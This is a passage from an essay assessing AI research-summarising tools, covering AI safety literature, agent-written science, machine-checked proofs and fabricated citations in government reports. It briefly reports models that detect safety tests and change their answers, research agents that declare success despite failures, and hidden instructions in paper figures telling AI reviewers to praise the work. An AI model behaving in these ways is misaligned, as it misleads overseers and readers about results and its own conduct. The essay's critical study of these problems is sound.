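These would be useful, but all three describe only the claims in the summary. The dulaglutide sentence could link straight to the trial's conclusion and score well on coverage and depth, and a lenient judge would accept its warrant too. None of the figures would show that the dose and the 26 weeks were missing, even though, according to the essay's abstract, tools should report how much they removed. A tool could come closer to this by listing the paper's main conditions and marking those the summary leaves out.

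Spitale and Germani raise the strong objection that a busy reader's alternative is often to read nothing. They also cite a study in which ten physicians compared summaries of clinical texts written by the best adapted models with those written by experts, and judged the models' summaries as good in 45% of cases and better in 36%. They answer that a physician can fill in the background of a clinical note, whereas the conditions of a research finding are part of the finding.

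JClub, an app that summarises new papers, gives each one a heading called "The result". Spitale and Germani ran no experiment for their essay, so JClub's AI summary of it lists under that heading their hope that reporting omissions would make summaries more useful and trustworthy.

### What a faithful explainer has to include

A faithful summary of the imaginary nurse study might read: "In one hospital, 60 night-shift nurses spent 20 minutes under bright light before work for four weeks. They reacted 8% faster at 4 a.m. than 60 nurses who didn't, though gains from 1% to 15% would fit the data. The researchers didn't measure mistakes at work." This takes about ten seconds longer to read than "Bright light makes shift workers more alert". It includes what the researchers tested and on whom, how large and uncertain the effect was, and what they didn't measure.

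A study of AI is limited by which models and versions it tested, with what prompts, and when. The university where Peters works announced the 2025 study under the headline *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. The study's own coders would have had to mark that headline as broad, because it is in the present tense and gives no date. The researchers had tested ten models between early 2024 and March 2025, and six of the ten drew significantly broader conclusions than the abstracts did. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't claim that those broader conclusions were false, only that the original texts hadn't drawn them.

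## Can the tools follow research on AI and its safety?

Everyone who follows AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, has to deal with findings that can go out of date quickly. What researchers learn about a chatbot may stop applying within months, when the company replaces the model, whereas a drug stays the same and findings about it can hold for decades.

The literature also differs from medicine's. Safety researchers publish mostly preprints, along with laboratory reports, posts on sites such as the Alignment Forum, and system cards, in which companies describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Much of this never appears in a journal. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of 683 papers, puts peer-reviewed work in its top tier of evidence, preprints with substantial experiments in the third, and blogs and project reports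 in the fourth. That ranking makes sense for experiments but works less well for incidents, because the company involved often documents them first. The survey cites two OpenAI incident pages but leaves them out of its paper count, and a tool that searched only for papers would miss them.

AI companies write much of the evidence about their own products. Drug companies do too, but they generally have to register their trials and show the data to a regulator. With a system card, the company largely chooses the tests and what to publish, so a tool can summarise the card accurately and still give the reader only the company's account.

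Safety tests are getting harder to interpret. According to AIAIAI.FYI's live digest *AI safety*, OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. A low rate of bad behaviour in testing may therefore not hold in ordinary use, and a summary that gives only the rate leaves out an important caveat.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the field's lack of stable scientific consensus to the speed of technological change. Tools that overstate agreement are poorly suited to such a field, and all three did so when they synthesised the Spanish plume literature.

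### Free to read but hard to find

Paywalls should matter less here than in meteorology, because most AI papers are free on arXiv. But tools can still miss free papers, as the test on surveys of language model research showed. Some full texts are also unavailable. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, surveyed 101 papers on AI systems that do research and had no accessible full text for 25 of the records.

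It matters more that safety research is published in many different places. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) included the output of more than 20 organisations in its collection of safety papers, among them Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator METR. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety tests for language models, searched Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar but had to remove papers from other fields that matched a keyword, such as work on iPhone "jailbreaks". (In AI safety, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules.) For other papers, it used four regularly updated lists on GitHub, a site for sharing code, instead.

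Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin had a similar experience with software. Of the 139 projects in their survey, 83 came from two lists that other people had compiled, and none came from an undirected GitHub search alone.

An academic tool that searches an index of papers will miss most forum posts and system cards. A general agent can reach them, so Tay's preference for academic tools is a disadvantage here. The general agent will also find news stories and rumours about the same models.

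A summary can also become outdated when researchers revise the paper. arXiv keeps every version, and researchers sometimes temper their conclusions in later ones, as the AgentSLR team did with its speed-up, but a summary of the first version doesn't reflect those changes.

Results can also become outdated without being revised. Suppose a system card in March reports that jailbreaks succeed 20% of the time, the company changes the model in May and reports 2%, and a paper in June describes a new attack that succeeds 60% of the time. A tool that read all three might write that jailbreaks succeed in 2% to 60% of attempts. Each number has a source, but the range doesn't describe any model people have used, because it combines results from different versions and different attacks.

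### From posting to summary

arXiv usually lists a paper within a day or two of submission. How soon a tool can use it depends on the tool's index. OpenScholar's fixed collection was 16 months old by the time *Nature* published the system.

Retrieval can add a longer delay if the tool favours much-cited papers, as OpenScholar does. A new paper may be in the index for months without ranking high enough for the model to read it. This is a particular problem in a field where results may go out of date before they collect citations.

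Surveys lag further behind. The main analysis in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), posted in April 2026, covers papers up to April 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5. The researchers consider the cutoff a minor limitation because a scan of later work added seven entries and confirmed all four of their main findings. But seven is few for a year of research on a busy subject, and the scan was probably much less thorough than the original search, which produced 116 papers.

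Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin used AI agents to draft the entries in their survey and reduced the gap between the end of collection and the paper's date to five weeks, from 10 June to 15 July 2026.

### Digests and atlases

Automated digests are much faster. AIAIAI.FYI lists stories within minutes and labels each "Reported" or "Confirmed". In ten consecutive stories from its safety feed, the five labelled "Confirmed" each had more than one source and the five labelled "Reported" each had one. The label therefore seems to reflect the number of sources, and several outlets can repeat one company's announcement. One "Confirmed" story relayed Perplexity's own account of how its defences stopped an attack. The feed is also broad, including stories on LinkedIn posts and a model that predicts how cars crumple in a crash.

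Paper atlases take longer to make and cover more research. Together AI's *The Year in AI Papers* contains AI-written summaries of about 1,000 papers from August 2025 to August 2026. The company started with 8,262 candidates, mostly from Hugging Face Daily Papers, a popular selection, and added verified research from five leading laboratories. Three models then each summarised all 1,000 papers, which total 30,681 pages.

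The job cost $3.99 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, $6.00 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $35.76 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Together AI calls this a cost comparison, "not a factual-quality ranking". At the lowest price, summarising all 42,152 papers submitted to arXiv in October 2026 would cost about $170. A person who spent five minutes checking each summary would need around 3,500 hours.

Selecting papers by citations and popularity introduces a bias. Both are good signs that researchers in general are using a paper, but a new warning about a safety problem may have neither. The three most cited papers in the atlas are all developers' reports on their own models, and safety is not among the six topics on its front page. Each summary also covers one fixed version of its paper.

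Longterm Wiki's *Technical AI Safety Research* (2026) is closer to the subject. Its page data include an LLM-written summary of the field, a quality score of 66 and an update date of 29 January 2026. The date is more useful than the score, which is hard to interpret without knowing who or what assigned it.

### Surveys of the safety field

People still write some of the best-known overviews. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* is the third in an annual series. Its writers went through arXiv papers, Alignment Forum posts and Twitter, which suits the field better than a paper index does because the research is scattered across different venues. They wrote the text themselves and disclosed where they had used language models. They also say that they are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent only about two hours on each entry. One reader asked in the public comments how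 much of the post was AI-written.

Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin checked AI-drafted material more systematically for their survey. An AI agent filled in a form for each paper or software project, and they settled disputed cases and reviewed the collection. They then checked 538 of the entries that their conclusions depended on against exact passages from the sources. For claims that something was absent, such as "no language-model judge", they required a record of what the search had covered.

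They give results by category for 425 of those entries. The source contradicted 23 of them, or about 5%. Twenty of the 23 were in two categories: which design patterns a system uses (10 of 64 entries) and how costly each round of its work is (10 of 59). In the four categories behind the survey's main tables, the source contradicted none of the 176 entries. That is encouraging, but the check covered only 54 of the 240 records, so it can't rule out errors in the rest.

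Checking one of these claims still takes a reader a lot of work, because only 230 of the survey's 3,547 pinned references appear next to the claim they support. The rest are in a list for the whole page.

The main human-written work to compare these tools with is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Around 100 experts contribute, and a panel nominated by governments and international bodies advises them. The first edition came out in January 2025. Because a yearly report couldn't keep up, the team issued two shorter updates in October and November 2025, and the second edition followed in February 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, sets out what researchers should work on next. Named people are responsible for both documents, but neither can cover models released after July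 2026.

### What tests on safety papers can show

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review of work on languages with little training text, such as Hausa and Yoruba, gives a small measurement of how well AI can screen papers. The researchers had about 1,300 papers after removing duplicates, and a simple program cut these to 242 by date and keywords. Claude Sonnet then selected 70. The researchers kept 50 of those and, after checking, found nothing useful among the 172 that Claude had rejected.

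The model kept all 50 relevant papers, though at 95% confidence its true sensitivity could be as low as 94%. This fits the good screening scores from medicine and suggests that a model can apply written criteria to safety papers about as well as to clinical ones. The result doesn't cover the roughly 1,060 papers that the keyword program removed first, or any the searches missed.

The evidence on recall comes from neighbouring subjects, where recall is mostly poor for open-ended searches. There is little reason to expect better on AI safety, where the relevant work is spread over more places. A fair test would need an independent list of recent work that includes forum posts and system cards. The yearly shallow review might be a starting point for that list, provided the tool being tested couldn't open it.

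Until someone runs that test, it is safest to run a digest like a living review, with the question and sources fixed in advance. A digest limited to named laboratories, institutes and forums will miss newcomers, but its readers will know which sources it covers.

### When AI does the research

AI also writes some of the research that these tools have to follow. Torres summarises *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 paper by Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors. Over twelve weeks, 936 AI agents across 35 human-run laboratories produced 936 studies with code and data, or 78 a week. The agents exchanged 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms that they created.

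Raters compared the agents' studies with recent preprints by humans without knowing which were which. They scored the agents' work higher for rigour and measured claims but lower for novelty and significance. The full archive is public.

An AI tool could summarise all 936 studies for a few dollars, and a coding agent could rerun the analyses, which most readers of human papers never do. Deciding which studies deserve attention is harder. Rigour and careful wording are relatively easy to check automatically, but the agents already did well on both, so filtering on them would remove few studies. The raters criticised the studies' significance, and in the plume study the tools were poor at recognising which articles mattered.

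AI-written papers can also conflict with one another. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes a separate project, Research City, with about ten thousand agents. Several of its laboratories tested the same claim without communicating and did not all reach the same answer. An accurate summary of only one of those papers would make an open question look settled. The project recorded the disagreement and opened a new call for research to resolve it, so a summarising tool could find the disagreement if it looked beyond the single paper.

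Some AI-written conclusions are wrong. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes six agents that worked on four research ideas, three of which failed. The agents, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, tended to declare success despite obvious failures. Newer models may do this less, but a faithful summary of a paper written by agents like these would repeat the mistake, and only checking the data would expose it. Papers can also contain hidden instructions for AI readers. Torres notes that the researcher Nick Brown found some in published figures, telling AI reviewers to give a positive assessment.

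In some safety research, AI tools summarise the literature for other AI agents. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), four "librarian" agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the literature and wrote a recipe for each method they found, with the settings needed to reproduce it. Research agents consulted these entries and added their own as they worked. An error in a recipe may come to light when an agent follows it and gets a bad result, but a wrong explanation of why a method works could go unnoticed for much longer.

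### A proof that nobody had read

The most extreme case comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and of a more general version. He found the proof with Claude. The release was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035* that there was no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

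The Lean community certified the proof the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes Rubinstein's own checks at the University of Waterloo, including one in which a second, independently written checker went through 1,484,729 definitions and results without an error. The checks show that the theorem is true but don't explain why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

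On 24 November three mathematicians, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman, proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, to get a proof that people can read out of the Lean code. They also want to coordinate the checking, sort out the related literature and study the new mathematics. Others had already started, mostly with AI doing the drafting:

| Version | Date | Length | Machine-checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
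| Alpöge's original | 20 November | About 17 million lines | Yes |
| Rubinstein's guide | 22 November | 265 pages | No, and it rests on 13 unproved hypotheses |
| Readable Lean edition by Luke Sernau and colleagues | 25 November | About 300,000 lines | Yes |
| Compact Lean edition by the same team | 25 November | About 76,000 lines | Yes |
| Jimmie Adriazola's account | By 30 November | 73 pages | No, but it lists the steps it takes on trust |

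An AI tool can drastically shorten a Lean proof without risking its correctness, because Lean checks the new version from scratch, a safeguard that summaries of ordinary papers lack. The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original and proves the same five theorems.

Lean's check no longer applies once a proof is translated into prose, and a lot can change between the two forms. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who saw Lean accept it might conclude that the original argument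 was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One step in the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the nearest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. They claim only that the Lean check doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong.

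Their examples go from prose to Lean, but the same gap exists when AI explains Lean code in prose. An AI-written explanation of the Riemann proof could misdescribe a step, and Lean would still accept the underlying code. One remedy is to link the explanation to the code in small pieces. Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and maps 107 Lean declarations. It also marks which links a machine has checked separately, though so far these cover only two of the main implications.

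*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes another approach, which Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol took in their first paper on an AI-made proof about fluids. They used machines to decipher the proof and compared the resulting statements with the machine-checked version, but didn't claim to have verified the whole construction.

AI can also help find errors in proofs that people wrote. On the day Alpöge announced his result, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to McBurnett, about 90 people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and found that the whole claim depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

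The tools are weaker at explaining. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, finds that AI-written mathematics often gives too much space to trivial steps and too little to novel ones, and fails to connect the result to earlier work. Similarly, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invite volunteers to rewrite OpenAI's written proofs because they can be hard to follow and can have incomplete citations.

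Tao also worries about text that is too smooth. Human authors tend to leave signs of difficulty, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which help readers see where to slow down. Nobody can yet add those signs to the Riemann proof. Even Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

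## Can officials rely on these tools?

Officials usually need a one- or two-page summary by a deadline, on a subject they may never have studied, and they or their minister will have to defend it in public. A mistake may become part of a funding rule before anyone notices it.

The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office pays a team of researchers to answer its officials' questions. The team spends one day researching a summary of the latest evidence and six days researching a rapid evidence review, and usually delivers the finished work within one or two months. According to Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, the questions are often on emerging, under-researched or highly specific topics. Search tools have the least research to find on these topics.

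Someone outside the subject is also less likely to notice when an answer is lopsided. In September 2025 McGill OSS asked Consensus three times how safe acetaminophen (paracetamol) is in pregnancy. All three answers mentioned a possible risk to the child's brain development, but only one added that the illness the mother was treating might be the real cause. Consensus also gave a favourable answer when asked about the "benefits" of cupping, but a sceptical one, based on different papers, when asked about the "scientific consensus". An official who asks once, using her minister's wording, won't see how the answers vary.

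### Two British tests of evidence reviews

In early 2024 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy, had two junior researchers review how the spread of new technology affects UK growth and productivity. One worked without AI, and the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2, Elicit and Consensus. Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, recorded the hours each spent:

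| Phase | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The AI-assisted review took 23% less time. Revisions used up some of the time saved, because the government departments that had asked for the reviews thought the AI-assisted first draft was weaker.

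Egan and colleagues judged the final versions of the two reviews similar in quality. Each cited about 20 studies, but only four studies appeared in both. Each also described six ways technology affects growth, four of which the team counted as matching. One match is doubtful. The review written without AI found that larger firms can better absorb the cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted review found that new technology can lower costs and barriers to entry, especially for smaller firms. The team put both under "cost barriers", but an official deciding whether to subsidise small firms might draw opposite conclusions from them. With only one researcher per method, the test can't show how much of the difference came from AI, because two people working without it might have disagreed just as much.

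The Foreign Office pilot was larger but less precise. Between October 2024 and April 2025, ten researchers tried a general chat assistant, a research assistant and a systematic review program on 19 pieces of work. They rated the tools "ideal" for four pieces, "tolerable" for one, "superficial" for 11 and "no use" for three. They found the tools most useful for getting to know a topic and clarifying the question, and less useful for assessing sources and writing. Their comments on speed were 44% positive and 6% negative, while their comments on quality were 22% positive and 28% negative. The remaining comments on both were mixed.

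These are the opinions of people who write such reviews for a living, not measurements of accuracy. They observed that the research assistant favoured well-cited papers, typically by academics in the Global North. This is particularly relevant to a foreign ministry, because a question about a poorer country could turn up little work by that country's own researchers.

Both tests used tools that are now old. Avis and colleagues report that in 2024 two researchers, Haman and Školník, advised against using ChatGPT for literature reviews after finding that two-thirds of the papers it listed didn't exist. In 2025 they repeated the test with ChatGPT's deep research agent, which they strongly recommended.

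### Tools built for government

The UK government has tested one of its own tools, Consult, much more carefully, but Consult does a different job, sorting public responses to consultations into themes. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures with about 2,000 responses. It had an F1 score of 0.76 against expert reviewers and ranked the themes in almost the same order as they did.

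Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult's F1 scores against two groups of experts were 0.79 and 0.82, compared with 0.74 between the two groups. This is good evidence that Consult sorted these responses about as well as people do.

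The same press release also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of the groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison is weaker because Consult had two chances to match and each group had one. A third group of people would probably also have matched at least one of the others more than 55% of the time.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says officials will always review Consult's themes and how it sorts responses into them. Experts spent 22 hours checking its work on the water review. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports a median review time of 23 seconds per response in the Scottish evaluation. At that pace, 22 hours is enough to check about 3,400 responses, or 7% of the water review's total, so officials probably check only a sample in large consultations.

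Consult's scores are a poor guide to how well AI would review research for an official, because Consult is given all the responses and doesn't have to search for them or judge whether they are true.

Redbox, another in-house tool, was closer to what officials need for briefings. It summarised long documents and helped to draft briefing notes, and 5,330 officials used it at its peak. The government stopped developing it because commercial assistants such as Microsoft Copilot now do similar work. The government also cites a trial as evidence that Copilot could save officials two weeks a year, or roughly 20 minutes per working day. Neither figure measures whether the briefing notes were correct.

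### Failures where AI use is admitted or left traces

Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, has gathered five cases of AI errors in official documents, and there have been others. In some, the organisation responsible admits using AI. In others, the sources are certainly false, but the role of AI is inferred. Several of the findings come from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and checking citations, so it benefits from the publicity.

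In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte had to correct a report for Australia's employment department. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that it cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, which he suspected AI had invented (Fortune, 2025). The corrected version also dropped quotations attributed to a federal judge, according to Newser's *Australia Paid Deloitte $290K for a Report. There's an AI Issue*. Deloitte confirmed that generative AI had caused errors in the footnotes and reference list.

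GPTZero counted 19 invented citations among the report's 141 and put the refund at A$98,000, about 22% of the A$440,000 fee. Rest of World reported the refund as $290,000, but Newser's account shows that this was the whole fee in US dollars.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained sources invented by AI. Researchers at a German university of applied sciences had found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports were incorrect.

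Deloitte also wrote a 526-page report on health care for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which released it in May 2025. That November, Fortune (2025) reported that The Independent, a local news outlet, had found that the report cited made-up papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with papers they hadn't worked on. Deloitte reissued the report with corrected citations. Rest of World attributes the errors to generative AI.

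The best-known American case is the Make America Healthy Again report on children's health, which a commission led by health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. released on 22 May 2025. Within a week, the news outlet NOTUS and others had found that some of the studies it cited didn't exist. The Washington Post found that some of its web addresses contained a tag often taken as a sign of ChatGPT. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", and a corrected version appeared within hours. Esau, Cui and Shmatko later used GPTZero's software to identify nine fabricated sources (*Making America Hallucinate Again*).

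The tag is strong evidence that ChatGPT supplied some of the references, but it doesn't show who wrote the rest. PolitiFact notes that the first version put overprescription at 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases, citing an article that doesn't exist. The corrected version dropped the figures but still stated there was evidence of overprescription. A health department spokesman told Law360 that the substance of the report remained the same.

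### Failures where AI use is inferred

South Africa published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. News24 found that several of the journals it cited did not exist, and a civil rights group counted at least six invented sources among the 67 cited. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft after 17 days, and a notice dated 12 June made the withdrawal official, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). Malatsi called unchecked AI citations the "most plausible explanation". He is probably right, but he was inferring what his department had done. The chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees the department suggested that it not use ChatGPT this time, The Next Web reports.

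In August 2026 Judge Cooper barred the US health department from applying its new policy on teen pregnancy prevention grants while a lawsuit continues (*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Two county governments are among those suing, according to HealthDay (2026). Of seven articles the department had cited, two appeared to be invented and three weren't in the journals named.

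The judge called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", which is not a finding that the department used AI. Techdirt's headline, *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies*, goes further, but the order tells the department to stop applying the policy.

According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, only five of the 45 citations in KPMG's October 2025 report on how companies use AI agents accurately matched a real source. Another 28 were garbled versions of real sources, and 12 were too vague to trace. Of the 33 sources it could trace, GPTZero judged that 14 didn't support the report's claim at all and seven supported it only partly. The source for a claim about AI agents at KPN, a Dutch telecoms company, was about human agents.

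Four of the organisations in the report (UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London) disputed its account of them when the Financial Times asked, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation. GPTZero is therefore not the only source of evidence that the report contained false claims. The case that AI was involved rests partly on GPTZero's reasoning that people don't consistently paraphrase titles or mistake a source's subject for its author. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

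In another Australian case, citation errors appeared in the report on an A$3.48 million trial of age-checking technology for the country's ban on social media for under-16s. The report's writers acknowledged using ChatGPT for editing but denied that it had caused the errors, according to the site AInauten's summary of a Guardian story.

### Why the cases give no error rate

Newspapers report the failures that somebody catches, so a list of them can't show how often official documents contain AI errors. Rudge caught Deloitte's errors because he knew his colleague's work, and he might have missed a false book attributed to a stranger. GPTZero found the KPMG report with an automated search, and found four PwC reports the same way in a later instalment of its *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Calculating an error rate would also require a count of the reports it searched and found to be sound.

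The shares of bad references within the documents are also a poor guide. They are 9% in South Africa's draft, 5% in ENISA's report and 13% in Deloitte's Australian one, compared with probably under 1% in arXiv papers, but these three documents came to attention because they had bad references. The cases probably also over-represent invented sources, since proving that a book doesn't exist is much easier than proving that a report misread a real one.

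The cases show that several organisations published documents without basic checks. At a minute per title, looking up all 67 references in South Africa's draft would have taken just over an hour, and ENISA's 492 footnotes about a working day. Experts who spoke to Law360 were more concerned that nobody had caught the false citations in the American children's health report than that the report might have used AI.

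Uncaught errors can also spread. In The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns of "secondary hallucinations", because both people and AI systems reuse consultancies' reports. He has a product to sell, but the risk is real, because a tool can cite such a report accurately and still repeat its false claims.

### What officials would read otherwise

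The best argument for giving officials these tools is that many of them would otherwise read no research, or would rely on a lobbyist's summary. An official with two days and no research team can't carry out a six-day evidence review. If her alternative is a brief from an interested party, an AI report with a few bad citations might still leave her better informed. The two British tests don't measure this benefit because they compare the tools with trained researchers who had days or weeks to do the work.

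Officials who avoid AI tools can still encounter AI errors in what other people send them. The Guardian's *Concerns Over 'AI Slop' Used by Sydney University-Based Institute* (2026) describes an "evidence review" that an institute sent to Australian politicians while seeking A$20 million for gambling education. Some of the papers the review cited don't exist, and others reached the opposite conclusion.

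A Guardian analysis found dozens of submissions to Australian parliamentary inquiries that misdescribed research or invented sources, according to AInauten's *‘Scary’: how misinformation and AI hallucinations are infiltrating Australia’s parliament*. Some committee reports had already cited submissions in which most of the sources appeared to be invented. Downie (2026) writes in *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* that a Senate inquiry into climate misinformation received submissions with AI-generated fake content.

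AI tools could help officials check such material. McGill OSS asked Consensus to summarise two of the invented papers from the American children's health report, and it reported that it couldn't find either one. Two examples are limited evidence, but a tool that searches an index is well suited to this job, and an official can confirm the result by searching for the title.

The argument for replacing lobbyists' briefs with AI reports is plausible but untested. A proper test would give officials the same question and deadline, let some use an AI tool and others whatever they normally use, and have specialists mark the advice without knowing who had used the tool. It would also have to include questions on which the evidence is thin or contested, since officials ask many of those.

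For now, the evidence supports using the tools to get to know a subject, sort large numbers of consultation responses and look up other people's references. It doesn't support publishing their conclusions, or basing a decision on them, unless somebody has opened the sources that matter most. An official with only two days can do that for five or six claims, but not for 60.

### Rules on disclosure and checking

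UK government guidance, as Egan and colleagues quote it, warns that generative AI's output is "susceptible to bias and misinformation". The researchers in the Foreign Office pilot worked under stricter rules. They had to record how they used the tools, and they could not upload documents to them or use AI to write the text of their reviews.

The ban on uploading has a legal basis. Many tools require users to guarantee that they own the copyright in whatever they upload, which is rarely true of a journal article. Some also make users liable for the supplier's legal costs, often without limit. But the ban prevents officials from giving a tool the right papers to summarise. Doing so would avoid the errors that come from searching. A department could solve this by negotiating a contract that permits uploads, or by running a model on its own computers.

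The Innovation Research Caucus' *Using AI in Evaluation* (2025) proposes guidelines for UKRI, the UK's public research funder, to consider in making the use of AI in evaluations safe, transparent and responsible.

Newfoundland and Labrador changed its rules for contractors after the Deloitte report. Bidders must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning". The government can also assess the risks at any time before or after it awards a contract, using whatever tools it thinks necessary.

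The second part of that rule is more useful. Disclosure lets a department know that a report needs checking, but it depends on the contractor's honesty and doesn't find any errors. Contractors may also miss errors despite their own rules. KPMG said it expected its staff to validate content and verify sources, yet its report went out with 40 faulty or untraceable citations. A department that checks the references itself doesn't have to rely on the contractor's rules, but it needs someone with the time to follow up what the software flags.

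## Do readers end up better informed, or only more confident?

To find out, a researcher would have to test people. She could give several groups the same question and the same amount of time, and let one group read papers, another search the web and another use an AI tool, while a fourth got nothing to read. She would then take the material away, test what everyone knew and ask them how well they thought they had done. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

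| Group | Score on the test | Score they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Read papers | 70 | 65 |
| Searched the web | 55 | 60 |
| Used an AI tool | 50 | 75 |
| Read nothing | 20 | 20 |

Here the AI group knows far more than the people who read nothing, but it also overestimates its own knowledge by 25 points. So readers can end up both better informed and too confident. In a fast-moving field, overconfident readers have a false sense of being current, meaning they think they know the field better than a test would show.

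The test would also need questions whose right answer is "the evidence is weak" or "nobody has studied that". A reader whose summary left out a study's limits would do worst on those. The closest experiments each cover only part of this design.

### Illusions of understanding

The best-known argument that AI tools make people overconfident comes from *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett. They start from the fact that nobody knows much alone, so people rely on what others know. This works well but makes it easy for people to mistake others' understanding for their own. In one experiment they cite, people who were told that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about the phenomenon itself. In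 others, people who had searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew.

Messeri and Crockett expect the same from AI, including the tools they call Oracles, which search, evaluate and summarise the literature. They describe three illusions.

The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. For example, someone who reads that bright light speeds up night-shift nurses' reactions may feel that she knows why until a colleague asks her to explain it.

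Researchers who rely on AI may have an "illusion of exploratory breadth", believing they are considering every hypothesis they could test when they are considering only those that suit the tools. Agreement between two literature searches can give a similar impression of completeness.

The illusion of objectivity is the belief that a tool has no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's. Some scientists hope that an Oracle will cherry-pick the literature less than a human reviewer would. But a tool that searches mostly English-language journals and favours highly cited papers also selects which studies to include, and its users may not notice.

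Messeri and Crockett don't think better models will stop readers from overestimating their understanding, because the mistake is in how readers judge themselves. Their argument implies that even a flawless summary could mislead them in this way, since nothing in it would make them doubt how much they understand.

There are good objections to this argument. Textbooks and lectures can create the same illusions, and Messeri and Crockett accept that the illusion of depth long predates AI. It is also reasonable to rely on a trustworthy source without understanding everything behind it, as patients do with doctors. The article is an argument, so it gives no estimate of how large the effect is among people who use literature tools.

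Some evidence supports the more specific claim that people trust AI more than it deserves. In the experiments cited, people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective, when they had a lot to do, when the task was harder, and when it lay outside their own field. All four conditions apply to a civil servant who has a week to master a new line of research.

### Chatbot answers against web search

*Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, by the marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, covers the largest set of experiments on learning, with seven experiments and 10,462 participants. In most of them, people learned about an everyday topic with either a chatbot or ordinary web links, then wrote advice for a friend.

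In the first experiment in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025), 1,104 participants used either ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, with no time limit. They then wrote advice on it. According to the paper, the ChatGPT users put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic. Other people, who didn't know which tool each writer had used, found the ChatGPT users' advice less informative and less helpful, and were less likely to follow it.

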